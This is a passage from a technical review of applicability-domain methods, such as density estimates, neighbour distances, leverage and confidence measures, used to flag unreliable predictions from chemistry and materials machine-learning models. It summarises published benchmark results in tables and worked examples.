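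The bias *b*(*x*) arises because the neighbours' true values differ from the query's. The middle term is the noise that remains after averaging, and the last term is the noise in the new measurement.

Density affects the expected error mainly through the variance, which grows as density falls. If the bias and the noise are the same everywhere, lower density always means a larger expected error for this predictor. The proof assumes that the predictor works by local averaging, the property changes at a constant rate, and the noise is uniform. Queries must also follow the same relation between features and property as the training data, and the density estimate must be accurate enough to rank them by density.

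The effect can be small even when all of this holds. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and there is no bias. An average over 100 neighbours is typically off by 0.1, and an average over 4 neighbours by 0.5. When these predictions are compared with a new noisy measurement, the typical errors are 1.005 and 1.12, so a 25-fold drop in density raises the measured error by only 11%. If the noise were twice as large in the dense region, the error there would be 2.01, which is larger than in the sparse region.

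### A test with left-out clusters

The best evidence for the argument comes from Schultz and colleagues, who tested it on five data sets. Four are from materials science: energy barriers for impurity atoms moving through metals (408 points), yield strengths of steels (312), shifts in the temperature at which irradiated steels turn brittle (2,049), and critical temperatures of superconductors (6,252). The fifth is synthetic, generated from a known formula. They trained a random forest and ensembles of neural networks, support vector machines and linear regressions on each data set. The spread of predictions within an ensemble gives an error bar, which they rescaled to match the errors in cross-validation.

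Written as a formula, the density score described earlier is

*d*(*x*) = 1 − *p̂*(*x*)/max *p̂*(*a*)

where the maximum runs over all training points *a*.

A random split would have produced few queries unlike the training data, so the researchers also grouped each data set into two or three clusters, trained on all but one, and predicted the one left out. They repeated this with resampled versions of the clusters to get more test points. They pooled these predictions with those from ordinary random splits, so the queries ranged from very similar to the training data to quite different from it. For each data set and predictor, they then chose the value of *d* with the highest F1 score over the whole pool.

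They labelled the test queries by the four rules outlined earlier. The single-error rule limits the error to the mean absolute deviation of the training values. The group-error and uncertainty rules apply to groups of queries with similar *d*. Under the group-error rule, a group is in-domain if its root-mean-square error is smaller than the standard deviation of the property. The uncertainty rule divides each error by its error bar. If the error bars are right, these ratios follow a standard bell curve. The group is in-domain if its mismatch with that curve is smaller than that of a naive model, which always predicts the mean and gives the standard deviation as its error bar.

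### What the scores mean

Under the chemical rule, the F1 scores ranged from 0.71 to 1.00 over six tests. Accepting everything would have scored 0.67, because the two classes were the same size, so the lowest result is barely better. It came from the impurity data, where noble gases mostly scored as unlike the training data, but lanthanides scored as more similar to it than expected. On the impurity data, a precision of 95% required a cut-off of 0.45, which gave a recall of only 0.20. The results show that density tracks chemical resemblance, but they don't show that it tracks prediction error, because the rule uses no measured properties.

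The single-error rule is the most relevant to someone with one query. The F1 score was at least 0.7 in 18 of the 20 combinations of data set and predictor, but accepting every query with no check at all would reach 0.7 in 14 of the 20. The table gives the results for the random forest. Average precision summarises precision over all possible cut-offs, and an uninformative score would have an average precision about equal to the in-domain share.

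| Data set | In-domain share | F1, accepting everything | F1, tuned cut-off | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impurity diffusion | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Synthetic | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Irradiated steel | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Steel strength | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| Superconductors | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.79 |

In the last three rows, the tuned cut-off rejected almost nothing. This happened in 7 of the 20 combinations overall. Schultz and colleagues acknowledge the problem and advise choosing a stricter cut-off when it occurs.

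The score still ranked predictions better than chance in those cases. Average precision exceeded the in-domain share in all 20 combinations, by 0.08 to 0.48. The score therefore tends to place bad predictions farther from the training data, and the main problem is that F1 is a poor guide for choosing the cutoff.

Density is much more useful for finding gross failures than for grading good predictions. For the random forest on the synthetic data, the researchers tightened the definition of an acceptable error from 1 times the mean absolute deviation to 0.25 times. Precision stayed high, at 0.97, but recall fell from 0.86 to 0.73. At 0.01 times, precision fell to 0.19. Most of the large random forest errors on the impurity data were at *d* = 1, where the density is zero, so much of the benefit on that data came from knowing whether a query was near any training data.

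### Averages over groups

For the group rules, the researchers sorted the held-out points by *d* and split them into ten bins. Under the group-error rule, a single cut-off separated good bins from bad ones perfectly in 16 of 20 combinations, and the lowest F1 score was 0.76.

A perfect score here means the average error crossed the threshold only once as *d* increased. With ten bins, half of them in-domain, a random order would produce this once in 252 tries, so the trend is very unlikely to be luck. But an average over a bin can hide large individual errors, and the results for single errors are much weaker with the same predictors and data sets.

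Schultz and colleagues caution that *d* can influence the labels used to test it, because it decides which points share a bin. They consider the effect modest and note that the chemical and single-error rules need no bins. They also warn that tuning the cut-off to maximise F1 can overfit and that the number of bins affects the result.

The uncertainty rule gave more mixed results. The F1 score exceeded 0.7 in 11 of 20 combinations, and two combinations did worse than a naive baseline. The predictor made a large difference. The random forest had a perfect F1 on all five data sets, while the neural networks had a perfect F1 only on the irradiated steels. On steel strength, the same density score had an F1 of 1.00 with the random forest and 0.36 with the neural networks.

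In a control test, the researchers shuffled the measured values of the synthetic data so that there was nothing to learn. The random forest then did worse than guessing the mean at every level of *d*, including in the densest bin. The researchers reasonably argue that no domain method can fix a predictor that has learned nothing. Still, a user who looks only at densities would get no warning, whereas the tuned cut-off detects the problem because it uses measured errors.

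Another test used synthetic data without distinct clusters. The left-out clusters lay too close to the training data to give a useful cut-off. This suggests that the main results depend a good deal on the contrast between random splits and left-out clusters, and they are probably less informative about queries that are only moderately unusual. The test with up to 1,000 features, described earlier, is another reason to be careful with long lists of descriptors.

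### Later use in materials screening

The method was in use before the 2025 paper. In *Machine Learning Materials Properties with Accurate Predictions, Uncertainty Estimates, Domain Guidance*, Jacobs, Schultz and colleagues (2024) added density-based domain guidance to random forests that predict 33 properties, from the strength of concrete to the bandgaps of semiconductors. They limited most of these models to 25 features, and left out networks that take a material's atomic structure directly as input because nobody had validated the domain method for them.

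The work-function search by Meng and colleagues in 2026 found the same trend on a much larger data set. Over 58,332 surfaces, both the binned error and the mismatch of the error bars rose with *d*. Their final quantum-mechanical calculations included only surfaces that passed the density check. About 80% of the results agreed with the predictions within the error bars, but without rejected surfaces for comparison, the search doesn't show how much the check helped.

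The forest also tended to overestimate the work function of candidates at the high end, even when they passed the check. A search that picks the highest of millions of predictions will favour those that are too high by chance, in dense regions as well as sparse ones.

### Density depends on the coordinates

A query's density depends on how the user represents its features. Suppose round particles have radii spread evenly between 0 and 1. The density is 1 throughout, so no particle lies in a sparse region. If the user instead records the squared radius, which is proportional to the cross-sectional area, the density at a value *v* is 1/(2√*v*). This is 5 for a particle of radius 0.1 and 0.56 for one of radius 0.9.

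A rule that rejects the 5% of particles with the lowest density now rejects those with a radius above 0.95. If the user records the square root of the radius, the same rule rejects those with a radius below 0.05. The particles are the same in both cases, and a random forest's predictions are nearly the same because its trees use only the order of the values. Therefore, at most one of the two density rankings can match the forest's errors.

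Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, show how general the problem is. If an invertible function *f* recodes a single feature, the new density is

*p*_new(*f*(*x*)) = *p*(*x*)/|*f*′(*x*)|

Density falls where *f* spreads points apart and rises where it squeezes them together. With several features, the Jacobian determinant replaces the slope. It is the factor by which *f* expands volume near *x*.

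A change of coordinates can turn the point of highest density into the point of lowest density. For example, a three-dimensional bell curve has its highest density at the centre. If the user instead describes each point by its distance from the centre and two angles, this multiplies the density by the squared distance, so the density becomes zero at the centre and peaks 1.4 standard deviations away.

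Under weak conditions, a change of coordinates can remove all differences in density. It replaces the first feature with its cumulative probability, the second with its cumulative probability given the first, and so on. The data are then uniformly distributed over a cube, where every point has density 1, so no density score can rank them. Le Lan and Dinh also show how to change a single feature so that the densities match any chosen score, including one that reverses the original ranking.

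These results assume that the user knows the density perfectly, so more data or a better estimator would not help. The typicality test, which was designed for data with many features, does not help either. It accepts points whose log density is close to the average, rather than points with a high density. In the uniform cube, every point passes this test because the density is the same everywhere.

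Le Lan and Dinh compare density-based anomaly detection with classification. If a classifier can perfectly separate cats from dogs in one image format, another can do so in any format that keeps all the information. With limited data, the format matters because some formats make learning easier, but its influence should disappear as data accumulate. They propose holding anomaly detection to the same standard, which density-based methods fail. They conclude that anyone who uses density is making a strong assumption about the features and should state it.

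With one feature, the reliability of a predictor that averages neighbouring training points depends on how many of those points there are per unit of change in the property. If the property is *g*(*x*) and the density of training points is *p*(*x*), this number is proportional to *p*(*x*)/|*g*′(*x*)|. Recoding the feature divides *p* and *g*′ by the same factor, so the ratio stays the same. But calculating the ratio requires the slope of the property, which can't be determined from the inputs alone. A density check uses only *p*(*x*), so it assumes that the property changes at a roughly constant rate along whichever features the user chose.

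### Cliffs and simple laws

Properties often don't change at a constant rate. Chemists call it an activity cliff when a small change in a molecule's structure causes a large change in its activity. These cliffs can occur in dense regions.

In the six-point example (training points at 0, 1, 2, 8, 9 and 10), suppose the property is 0 for inputs up to 1.5 and 10 for larger inputs. A predictor joins neighbouring training points with straight lines. At 1.4 it predicts 4, but the true value is 0. At 5, in the middle of the gap, it predicts 10, which is correct. With a Gaussian bandwidth of 1, the density at 1.4 is over 90 times higher than at 5.

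The opposite case is a property that follows a simple law far beyond the training data. If the property really is a straight line plus noise, and the user fits a straight line to it, the variance of the prediction at *x* is

*σ*²(1/*n* + (*x* − *x̄*)²/Σ(*x*ᵢ − *x̄*)²)

where *x̄* is the mean of the training points. For the six points, *x̄* is 5 and the sum is 100.

| Point | Density (bandwidth 1) | Typical error of the fitted line |
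|---|---|---|
| Query 1 | 0.147 | 0.57*σ* |
| Training point 10 | 0.116 | 0.65*σ* |
| Query 5 | 0.0015 | 0.41*σ* |
| Query 14 | 0.00002 | 0.99*σ* |

The fitted line is most accurate at 5, where a density check would reject the query. For this predictor, distance to the mean ranks queries in exactly the right order, although it seemed absurd as a general measure of familiarity. But if the property is nonlinear in the gap, the line can be badly wrong at 5, and we can't tell from the training inputs whether it is.

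How well a prediction holds up outside the training range depends on the predictor. The pressure of a gas in a sealed container is nearly proportional to its absolute temperature. A straight line fitted to precise measurements between 280 and 320 kelvin will still be close at 600 kelvin, where the training density is zero. A random forest trained on the same measurements would predict roughly the pressure at 320 kelvin, which is too low by almost half. Meng and colleagues explain that a forest averages the training values in its leaves, which pulls its predictions towards the training range. The density score at 600 kelvin is the same for both predictors, so a cutoff that rejects the forest's poor prediction also rejects the line's accurate one.

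### Novelty against confidence

The density score doesn't use the measured outcomes, which in classification are the class labels. In 2017, Klingspohn and colleagues tested how much harder it is to identify unreliable predictions without them. They compared the two kinds of check distinguished earlier, novelty measures and confidence measures, on ten chemical data sets and six kinds of classifier.

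The novelty measures were distances and cosine similarities to the nearest training compounds, not kernel densities. The two are closely related, because a compound's nearest neighbours are closer to it where density is high. The main confidence measure was the classifier's own estimate of the class probability.

They scored each reliability measure by AUROC. They ranked the compounds by predicted class and reliability, with the most reliable predictions for each class at opposite ends, and checked how well this ranking separated the true classes. A random measure of reliability also scores well on this test if the classifier is accurate, so the guessing level is the share of each class that the classifier labels correctly, averaged over the classes, rather than the usual 0.5.

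The table shows on how many of the ten data sets a measure ranked predictions significantly better than chance.

| Classifier | Best confidence measure | Cosine similarity | Mean distance to five neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 10 | 5 | 4 |
| Neural networks | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| Support vector machine | 9 | 6 | 5 |
| Boosted ensemble | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Nearest neighbours | 10 | 7 | 8 |
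| Linear discriminant analysis | 9 | 6 | 6 |

In the average rankings, every confidence measure beat every novelty measure for all six classifiers. The novelty measures did relatively well with the nearest-neighbour classifier, as the density argument would suggest, because that classifier works by local averaging.

The Ames data, which record whether compounds cause mutations, show the size of the difference. With a random forest, the guessing level was 0.80 and the best possible value 0.96. The class probability reached 0.87, cosine similarity 0.81 and neighbour distance 0.79. The error rate stayed below 10% among the 30% of predictions ranked most reliable by class probability. It rose sharply over the lowest-ranked 10% to 20%, so rejecting the lowest-ranked fifth could avoid most of the worst predictions. When predictions were ranked by the novelty measures instead, the error rate hardly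 changed from one end of the ranking to the other.

Confidence measures didn't always help much either. On a liver toxicity dataset that the classifiers could barely learn, no measure separated good predictions from bad. On a set of factor Xa inhibitors, the random forest was so accurate that ranking its predictions at random already scored 0.954 out of a possible 0.998. The choice of measure mattered most on moderately difficult problems.

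Klingspohn and colleagues explain that novelty measures are weak because they flag isolated compounds regardless of whether the classifier is likely to get them wrong. The classifier may well misclassify an isolated compound near a badly placed class boundary, but it correctly classifies one that lies in the tail of its class, far from the boundary. In the six-point example with class A on the left and class B on the right, query 14 is of the second kind if class B simply continues to the right. The researchers add that the 166 structural features they used for most of the data sets may have made the distances less precise. They still recommend novelty measures for noticing that a project has moved into new kinds of compounds, but consider them unsuitable for reducing the error rate.

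### When the error bars fail

A density check may still be useful even if the predictor's own confidence works much better, because uncertainty estimates may fail on unfamiliar inputs. *Explicit Applicability Domain Calculations Can Help Determine When Uncertainty Estimates Are Less Reliable* (Hosni, Gillet and Marchese Robinson, 2026) tests whether a separate domain check can identify where this happens.

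They trained random forests and gave the predictions calibrated uncertainties. To predict numerical properties, they used conformal regression, which produces an interval meant to contain the true value a chosen percentage of the time, here 68%. To predict classes, they used Venn–ABERS predictors, which produce calibrated class probabilities. Both methods assume, in somewhat different ways, that new compounds behave like those used for calibration.

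Their domain check compares a query's average distance to its three nearest training compounds with the same average for the training compounds. It rejects the query if its average falls in roughly the top 5% of a bell curve fitted to the training values. Like the measures Klingspohn and colleagues used, this average distance is related to density but is not a kernel density estimate.

The test compounds were chosen to differ from the training data, and came from later dates or from clusters left out of training. The table shows the share of data sets, or of time splits, in which results were worse outside the domain. The ranges reflect the use of several performance measures and sometimes more than one test set.

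| Data | Predictions worse outside | Significantly worse | Uncertainties worse outside | Significantly worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 ChEMBL classification sets | 67–83% | 17–50% | 25–92% | 0–50% |
| 12 Tox21 toxicity sets | 25–100% | 0% | 67–100% | 0% |
| 21 ChEMBL regression sets | 85–100% | 0–5% | 60–95% | 0–20% |
| Soil persistence, 4 time splits | 0–75% | 0% | 75–100% | 0% |
| Oil–water partition, 4 time splits | 100% | 50–75% | 50–100% | 0–100% |

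Predictions are mostly worse outside the domain, as expected, but few of the differences are statistically significant. For the toxicity sets, this is probably because only 4 to 20 test compounds fell outside the domain. Where predictions were better outside the domain, Hosni and colleagues attribute the difference to chance.

The significant results for the uncertainties look weaker because one of the measures is the width of the intervals, and the researchers say that an interval that widens to match a larger error is working as intended. On the ChEMBL regression sets, width was the only uncertainty measure that differed significantly after correction for multiple testing. On the oil–water data, width accounts for the 100% figure. Only one of the four time splits showed a significant difference in whether the intervals contained the true value often enough.

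The coverage figures are more encouraging. On the oil–water data, the 68% intervals reached their target coverage inside the domain in two of four time splits and came very close in a third, but never reached it outside the domain. On the ChEMBL regression sets, average coverage was lower outside the domain in 75% of cases. Coverage inside the domain was also slightly below 68%, so the domain check restored only part of the lost coverage.

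On the ChEMBL classification sets, the check also rejected between 57% and 96% of the later compounds as outside the domain. A company that used only in-domain predictions, as advised, would often have no usable prediction for most of its new molecules. But many of the rejected predictions were poor. Across the two groups of classification sets, the forest did better than guessing in 76% of tests inside the domain and 46% of tests outside it.

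Hosni and colleagues found that the domain sometimes affected the accuracy of predictions more than it affected the uncertainties. They also note that earlier studies disagree about whether accuracy or uncertainties get worse for unfamiliar chemicals, partly because the studies used different data and performance measures.

### Replies open to defenders of density

The objection about coordinates applies to every method that uses similarity, including many predictors. A chemist who chooses features because nearby molecules tend to behave alike has already made the assumption that Le Lan and Dinh want stated. This reply is fair when someone has chosen the features with the property in mind, but weaker when software has generated and standardised hundreds of descriptors, because nobody has then considered whether equal distances mean equal changes in the property.

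Defenders can also say that single errors are a harsh test. Schultz and colleagues argue that even a perfect domain method would misjudge some individual predictions, because a bad model is sometimes right by luck and a good one sometimes looks wrong because the measurement was. They therefore give weight to the group results. This argument works for a user who screens thousands of materials and cares about the overall success rate, but it is less useful to someone deciding about one drug.

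The result from Klingspohn and colleagues still leaves a reason to use density, because few of their test compounds can have been truly foreign. They used fivefold cross-validation with mostly random splits, so nearly all the test compounds came from the same source as the training data. Under those conditions most errors occur near the boundary between classes, where a confidence measure is bound to do well. A classifier can still be confidently wrong about a new family of compounds, and tests with left-out clusters or later compounds are better suited to detecting this. It therefore makes sense to use density to reject foreign queries and the predictor's own uncertainty to sort the rest. As a practical simplification, Hosni and colleagues suggest treating predictions outside the domain as having the maximum uncertainty.

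The best reply is probably to drop the claim that low density means a large error, and to argue instead that low density leaves few held-out data for checking the predictor. Suppose a user holds out 1,000 compounds to measure a classifier's error rate. A region with 30% of the probability contains about 300 of them, and if the classifier gets all of these right, the user can be 95% confident that its error rate there is below 1%. A sparse region with 1% of the probability contains about 10, and getting all 10 right shows only that the error rate is below 26%, at the same confidence. The classifier may be just as accurate in the sparse region, but the user has too little evidence to show it. Measuring a few more compounds there would be more informative than any refinement of the density estimate.

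## Comparison with distance-based definitions

The simplest alternative to a density estimate is a distance check, which rejects a query that lies too far from the training data. Several distance checks rank queries in the same order as a density estimate, so the choice between the two often matters little.

### Distances that are densities

Suppose the *k*th nearest training point to a query is at distance *r*. A ball of radius *r* around the query then holds *k* of the *n* training points, or a share *k*/*n* of the data. Dividing this share by the ball's volume gives a density estimate:

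*p̂*(*x*) = *k*/(*nV*ᵈ*r*^*d*)

*V*ᵈ is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in *d* dimensions. Only *r* differs from query to query, so the estimated density falls as *r* grows, and ranking queries from highest to lowest density gives the same order as ranking them from smallest to largest *r*.

For the six training points 0, 1, 2, 8, 9 and 10, with *k* = 2, the second-nearest point is 1 away from query 1, 3 away from query 5 and 5 away from query 14. The corresponding density estimates are 0.17, 0.056 and 0.033. A Gaussian kernel with bandwidth 1 ranks the queries in the same order, although its densities fall much faster. The neighbour-based estimate falls so slowly that its total over the whole space is infinite, so it isn't a proper density, but this doesn't affect the ranking. Many programs average the distances to the *k* nearest points instead of using only the *k*th, which can change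 the order slightly. The paper on *scikit-fingerprints*, a Python library with eleven domain checks, groups nearest neighbours and distance to the mean under one heading, "distance and density approaches".

Mahalanobis distance to the mean and leverage, a common domain check for regression models, both rank queries as a single Gaussian does. For a straight-line fit with one feature, leverage is the factor that multiplies *σ*² in the variance formula given earlier. The usual cut-off is three times the average leverage of the training points. For the six points this is 1, and query 14 has a leverage of 0.98, so the check accepts all three queries. Leverage is well justified when the predictor is itself a linear regression, but for a random forest or a neural network it only ranks queries by the density of a single Gaussian.

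With a very narrow bandwidth, a Gaussian kernel density estimate ranks queries by distance to their nearest training point, because that point contributes almost all of the density. With a very wide bandwidth, it ranks them by distance to the mean of the training data, which is why queries 1 and 5 switched places in the six-point example. When there are many features, even a standard bandwidth can be narrow enough for the nearest points to dominate. For example, with 1,000 training points, 25 standardised features and Scott's bandwidth of 0.79, a training point at a distance of 4.5 adds about 45 times as much to the density as one at a distance of 5.

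With an Epanechnikov kernel, accepting every query with a density above zero is exactly equivalent to a nearest-neighbour test with the bandwidth as its radius. Schultz and colleagues used this kernel, and most of the cut-offs they tuned on single errors were at or near zero density. A nearest-neighbour distance could probably have given mostly the same results.

### Where the rankings differ

The two families treat isolated points and small groups differently. If the training set has a seventh point at 30, queries at 1.5 and 30.5 are both 0.5 from their nearest neighbour. The nearest-neighbour distance is therefore the same for both, although 1.5 has three training points nearby and 30.5 has only one. With a Gaussian bandwidth of 1, the density is 2.4 times higher at 1.5 than at 30.5. The average distance to the three nearest neighbours separates the queries far more sharply, at 0.8 for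 1.5 and 14.2 for 30.5.

This sharpness is a drawback if the isolated points are a small but valid family. Suppose we add an eighth point at 31. The density at 30.5 is now 84% of the density at 1.5, so most cut-offs would accept both queries. The average distance to three neighbours is still 7.2 at 30.5, because the third neighbour is in another group. A neighbour check rejects any family with fewer than *k* members, however tightly packed, so *k* should be no larger than the smallest family the user wants to keep.

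Neither family works well when groups differ in spread. In the earlier example with a tight group at 0, 0.1 and 0.2 and a loose one at 8, 10 and 12, no single bandwidth suited both. Points in the loose group are 2 from their nearest neighbour, so a nearest-neighbour cut-off large enough to include them also accepts a query at 2, which is 1.8 from the tight group.

Some distance methods fix this by comparing a query's distances with those of its neighbours. In the simplest version, the user divides the query's distance to its nearest neighbour by that neighbour's distance to its own nearest neighbour. The ratio is 18 for the query at 2 and 0.5 for a query at 9, inside the loose group. The local outlier factor (LOF) is a more elaborate version that uses *k* neighbours at each step. Like an adaptive bandwidth in density estimation, it adjusts to the local spacing of the data.

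### An early test on bioconcentration

Density estimates can look better than distances simply because they reject more. Sahigara, Mansouri and colleagues (2012) provide an example in *Comparison of Different Approaches to Define the Applicability Domain of QSAR Models*. They rebuilt two published neural networks, model 2 and model 5, that predict the bioconcentration factor, a measure of how much a chemical builds up in living things. Each network used five descriptors and was trained on 378 compounds. One test set was a random 95 compounds from the same source. The other was 108 compounds from the software package EPI Suite and was less like the training data.

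The density method placed a Gaussian on each training compound and set its cut-off at a percentile of the training densities. The main distance method averaged a compound's distances to its five nearest training compounds and set its cut-off at the 95th percentile of that average across the training set. A stricter variant set the cut-off at the mean of the training averages plus half a standard deviation.

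The table gives results for the 108 EPI Suite compounds. *Q*² measures accuracy on the accepted compounds. It is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 when the typical error is as large as the spread of the training values.

| Check | Rejected, model 2 | *Q*², model 2 | Rejected, model 5 | *Q*², model 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.616 | 0 | 0.633 |
| Range check | 2 | 0.678 | 1 | 0.634 |
| Mahalanobis distance to the mean | 5 | 0.624 | 6 | 0.621 |
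| Convex hull | 31 | 0.721 | 21 | 0.643 |
| Five neighbours, 95th percentile | 13 | 0.745 | 7 | 0.656 |
| Five neighbours, stricter cut-off | 31 | 0.767 | 22 | 0.743 |
| Kernel density estimate | 46 | 0.766 | 47 | 0.813 |

In the paper's overall comparison, which left out the stricter cut-off, the density estimate had the highest *Q*² on both models but rejected more than 40% of the compounds. With the stricter cut-off, the five-neighbour distance matched its *Q*² on model 2 and rejected 31 compounds instead of 46. On model 5, the density estimate had a higher *Q*² but rejected more than twice as many compounds as the five-neighbour distance, so the figures don't show which method ranks compounds better. The convex hull rejected almost the same number of compounds as the stricter neighbour check, which was more accurate on both models.

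Much of the improvement on model 2 came from removing a few compounds. Sahigara and colleagues identify three whose values the network badly underestimated, all of which were rejected by several of the checks. The range check raised *Q*² from 0.616 to 0.678 by removing only two compounds.

The density estimate also rejected 29 and 28 of the 95 compounds from the random split, while the five-neighbour distance rejected 8 and 1 at the 95th percentile. These compounds came from the same source as the training data, so a well-placed cut-off should have accepted nearly all of them. The density estimate probably rejected so many because each training compound counted towards its own density but was left out of its own neighbour distances. If so, the paper's main contrast between density and distance comes from a cut-off error that leave-one-out scores would remove.

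Sahigara and colleagues concluded that no approach was sufficient for every case and advised trying all of them. Sahigara then developed a new method based on nearest neighbours and made it the focus of the doctoral thesis.

### Reaction rates and equilibria

One-class SVMs compare less favourably with distances. Rakhimbekova and colleagues tested eleven basic checks on models that predict properties of substitution, elimination, Diels–Alder and tautomerisation reactions, but did not include a kernel density estimate.

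They combined most of the checks with a rule that rejects any reaction whose centre (the atoms and bonds that change, plus their immediate neighbours) never appears in the training set. The table averages their results over the four data sets. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of bad predictions rejected and the share of good ones accepted, so accepting every prediction scores 0.5. They tuned each check to maximise balanced accuracy, except in the first two rows.

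| Check added to the reaction-centre rule | Average coverage | Average balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 0.65 |
| Nearest neighbour, standard cut-off | 92% | 0.69 |
| One-class SVM | 53% | 0.68 |
| Leverage | 81% | 0.73 |
| Nearest neighbour, tuned cut-off | 77% | 0.75 |
| Classifier trained on the predictor's errors | 84% | 0.82 |
| Spread of predictions in a random forest | 83% | 0.83 |

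The distance to the single nearest neighbour, with a cut-off taken from a formula, did about as well as a tuned one-class SVM and kept far more of the reactions. On substitution reactions, the SVM had better balanced accuracy (0.69 against 0.60), but its coverage was 49%, against 95% for the nearest-neighbour distance.

The checks in the last two rows use measured properties and outperform every check that uses inputs alone. Their gap from nearest-neighbour distance is larger than the gap between nearest-neighbour distance and leverage. A user with time to improve one thing should therefore probably start with the predictor's own uncertainty.

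Rakhimbekova and colleagues also tried their best-ranked checks on 105 new substitution reactions, including a group for which an earlier model had predicted nearly the same rate every time. The reaction-centre rule alone cut the root-mean-square error from 0.84 to 0.64 and kept 74% of the reactions. A tuned nearest-neighbour distance cut it to 0.22 but kept only 17%. Without the reaction-centre rule, neither the forest's spread nor the error classifier flagged any of that group of reactions when tuned for the difference in error. A check based on a chemist's knowledge of which structural change matters can sometimes work better than any general-purpose score.

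### Comparing methods at the same coverage

Coverage differed so much in these tests that the scores are hard to compare. Kaneko (2024), in *Evaluation and Optimization Methods for Applicability Domain Methods and Their Hyperparameters*, avoids the problem by comparing methods over the whole range of coverage. The procedure has four steps:

1. Predict every sample by cross-validation, so that no prediction comes from a model trained on that sample.
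2. Sort the samples from most to least familiar by the domain score.
3. Add the samples one at a time in that order, and calculate the coverage and the root-mean-square error of the samples included so far.
4. Plot error against coverage and measure the area under the curve, starting once there are enough samples for a stable error.

The area is

½ Σ (RMSE*ᵢ* + RMSE*ᵢ*₋₁)(coverage*ᵢ* − coverage*ᵢ*₋₁)

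and a smaller area is better. Suppose four predictions have errors of 1, 1, 2 and 4. If the score puts them in that order, the running error is 1, 1, 1.41 and 2.35, and the area from 25% to 100% coverage is 1.02. If the score reverses them, the running error is 4, 3.16, 2.65 and 2.35, and the area is 2.25. Both curves end at the same point, because at full coverage the order no longer matters.

Kaneko compared three methods on eight data sets: the average distance to *k* neighbours and the LOF, each with *k* from 1 to 30, and the one-class SVM with nu from 0.01 to 0.50. Kaneko used a fixed rule to set the SVM's kernel width. The table shows which of the 110 combinations had the smallest area.

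| Data set | Selected method | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Boiling point | Neighbour distance | *k* = 6 |
| Solubility in water | Neighbour distance | *k* = 30 |
| Melting point | Neighbour distance | *k* = 6 |
| Toxicity to a single-celled organism | Neighbour distance | *k* = 3 |
| Superconductors | LOF | *k* = 1 |
| Thermoelectric materials | One-class SVM | nu = 0.02 |
| Spectra of tablets, first set | One-class SVM | nu = 0.43 |
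| Spectra of tablets, second set | One-class SVM | nu = 0.13 |

Plain neighbour distance was the best choice on all four sets of molecules and on none of the other four data sets. Eight data sets are too few to generalize from, especially since the winning margins may have been small. Choosing the lowest of 110 areas also favours combinations that did well by luck, and the search covered more nu values for the SVM than values of *k* for either neighbour method. The selected setting needs to be checked on samples that were not used to select it.

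Another weakness of the area is that it gives as much weight to the curve between 10% and 20% coverage as to the curve between 80% and 90%, although few users would reject nine queries in ten. Users who expect to accept most queries can measure the area over only the high-coverage part of the curve. Even so, this is the most useful of the comparison methods here, because it needs no cut-off and works just as easily with a density estimate.

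### Combining several kinds of evidence

Recent work in chemistry has moved towards choosing a domain method separately for each model. In *ADvisor*, Piazza, Poles and colleagues (2025) compared established methods on regression models for chemical safety and released an open-source tool for repeating the comparison on other models. Their own composite method was preferred for the most properties, but no method was best for all of them.

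Piazza, Sortino and colleagues (2026), in *LogPpred*, used the tool on a model of how molecules divide between octanol, an oily alcohol, and water. The candidates included distance, leverage, geometric and density methods, and the tool again selected the composite. It combines four measures:

- the query's overall similarity to the training molecules
- a comparison of molecular fragments
- how well the prediction agrees with the measured values of similar molecules
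- how accurate the model was on similar test molecules

The predictor was trained on 80% of 13,536 molecules. The table gives its mean absolute error in the base-10 logarithm of the octanol–water ratio.

| Test data | Accepted | Error when accepted | Rejected | Error when rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random split of the same collection | 2,224 | 0.28 | 484 | 0.60 |
| Separate regulatory data | 342 | 0.62 | 310 | 1.08 |

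The composite separates good predictions from bad ones fairly well on both sets. The separate regulatory data are the better test, because the composite uses the model's accuracy on similar test molecules. If those molecules came from the random split, the first row looks better than it should. Accepted molecules from the regulatory data had a slightly larger average error than rejected molecules from the random split, so "in-domain" doesn't correspond to a fixed level of accuracy.

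Half of the composite's measures use measured values, so its success is little evidence of whether density or distance works better. Using measured values can, however, improve a neighbour check with little extra computation. Once the software has found a query's nearest neighbours, it can check whether their measured values agree with the prediction and with each other. This would catch some activity cliffs, which no density estimate can detect from the inputs alone.

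### The MOOD benchmark

The largest comparison by far is MOOD, the materials benchmark by Yu and colleagues in which isolation forests were no better than guessing. It covers five crystal properties: refractive index, shear modulus (resistance to a change of shape), bulk modulus (resistance to compression), the highest vibration frequency, and the formation energy of perovskites, a family of crystals with similar structures.

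For each property, the researchers trained four graph neural networks, which represent a crystal as atoms linked to their neighbours. They split the crystals into two groups using one of 15 rules, six about composition and nine about structure, such as whether a crystal contains oxygen or has cubic symmetry. They trained on 90% of the larger group, kept the other 10% as in-domain test data, and labelled the smaller group out-of-domain. Each test used equal numbers of in-domain and out-of-domain crystals. Dropping groups with fewer than 50 crystals left 264 settings, each a combination of property, network and rule. They trained the networks from three random starts.

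They then applied 15 detectors to the 64 to 256 features in each network's last layer before the output. The table gives the main results. Its last column covers the 153 settings in which the network's error was larger out-of-domain than in-domain. It shows the rise in AUROC associated with a doubling of the ratio between the two errors, calculated from the researchers' fitted slopes.

| Detector | Mean AUROC | Settings above 0.55 | Rise when the error ratio doubles |
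|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity to the nearest neighbour | 0.531 | 13.5% | 0.17 |
| LOF, 20 neighbours | 0.526 | 13.1% | 0.14 |
| Normalising flow | 0.520 | 9.0% | 0.13 |
| Kernel density estimate | 0.518 | 10.2% | 0.11 |
| Gaussian mixture (MDS-BIC) | 0.513 | 8.5% | 0.09 |
| Average distance to 20 neighbours | 0.512 | 10.4% | 0.09 |
| Average distance to 50 neighbours | 0.508 | 9.3% | 0.07 |
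| Isolation forest | 0.502 | 7.4% | 0.05 |
| One-class SVM | 0.496 | 7.4% | 0.02 |

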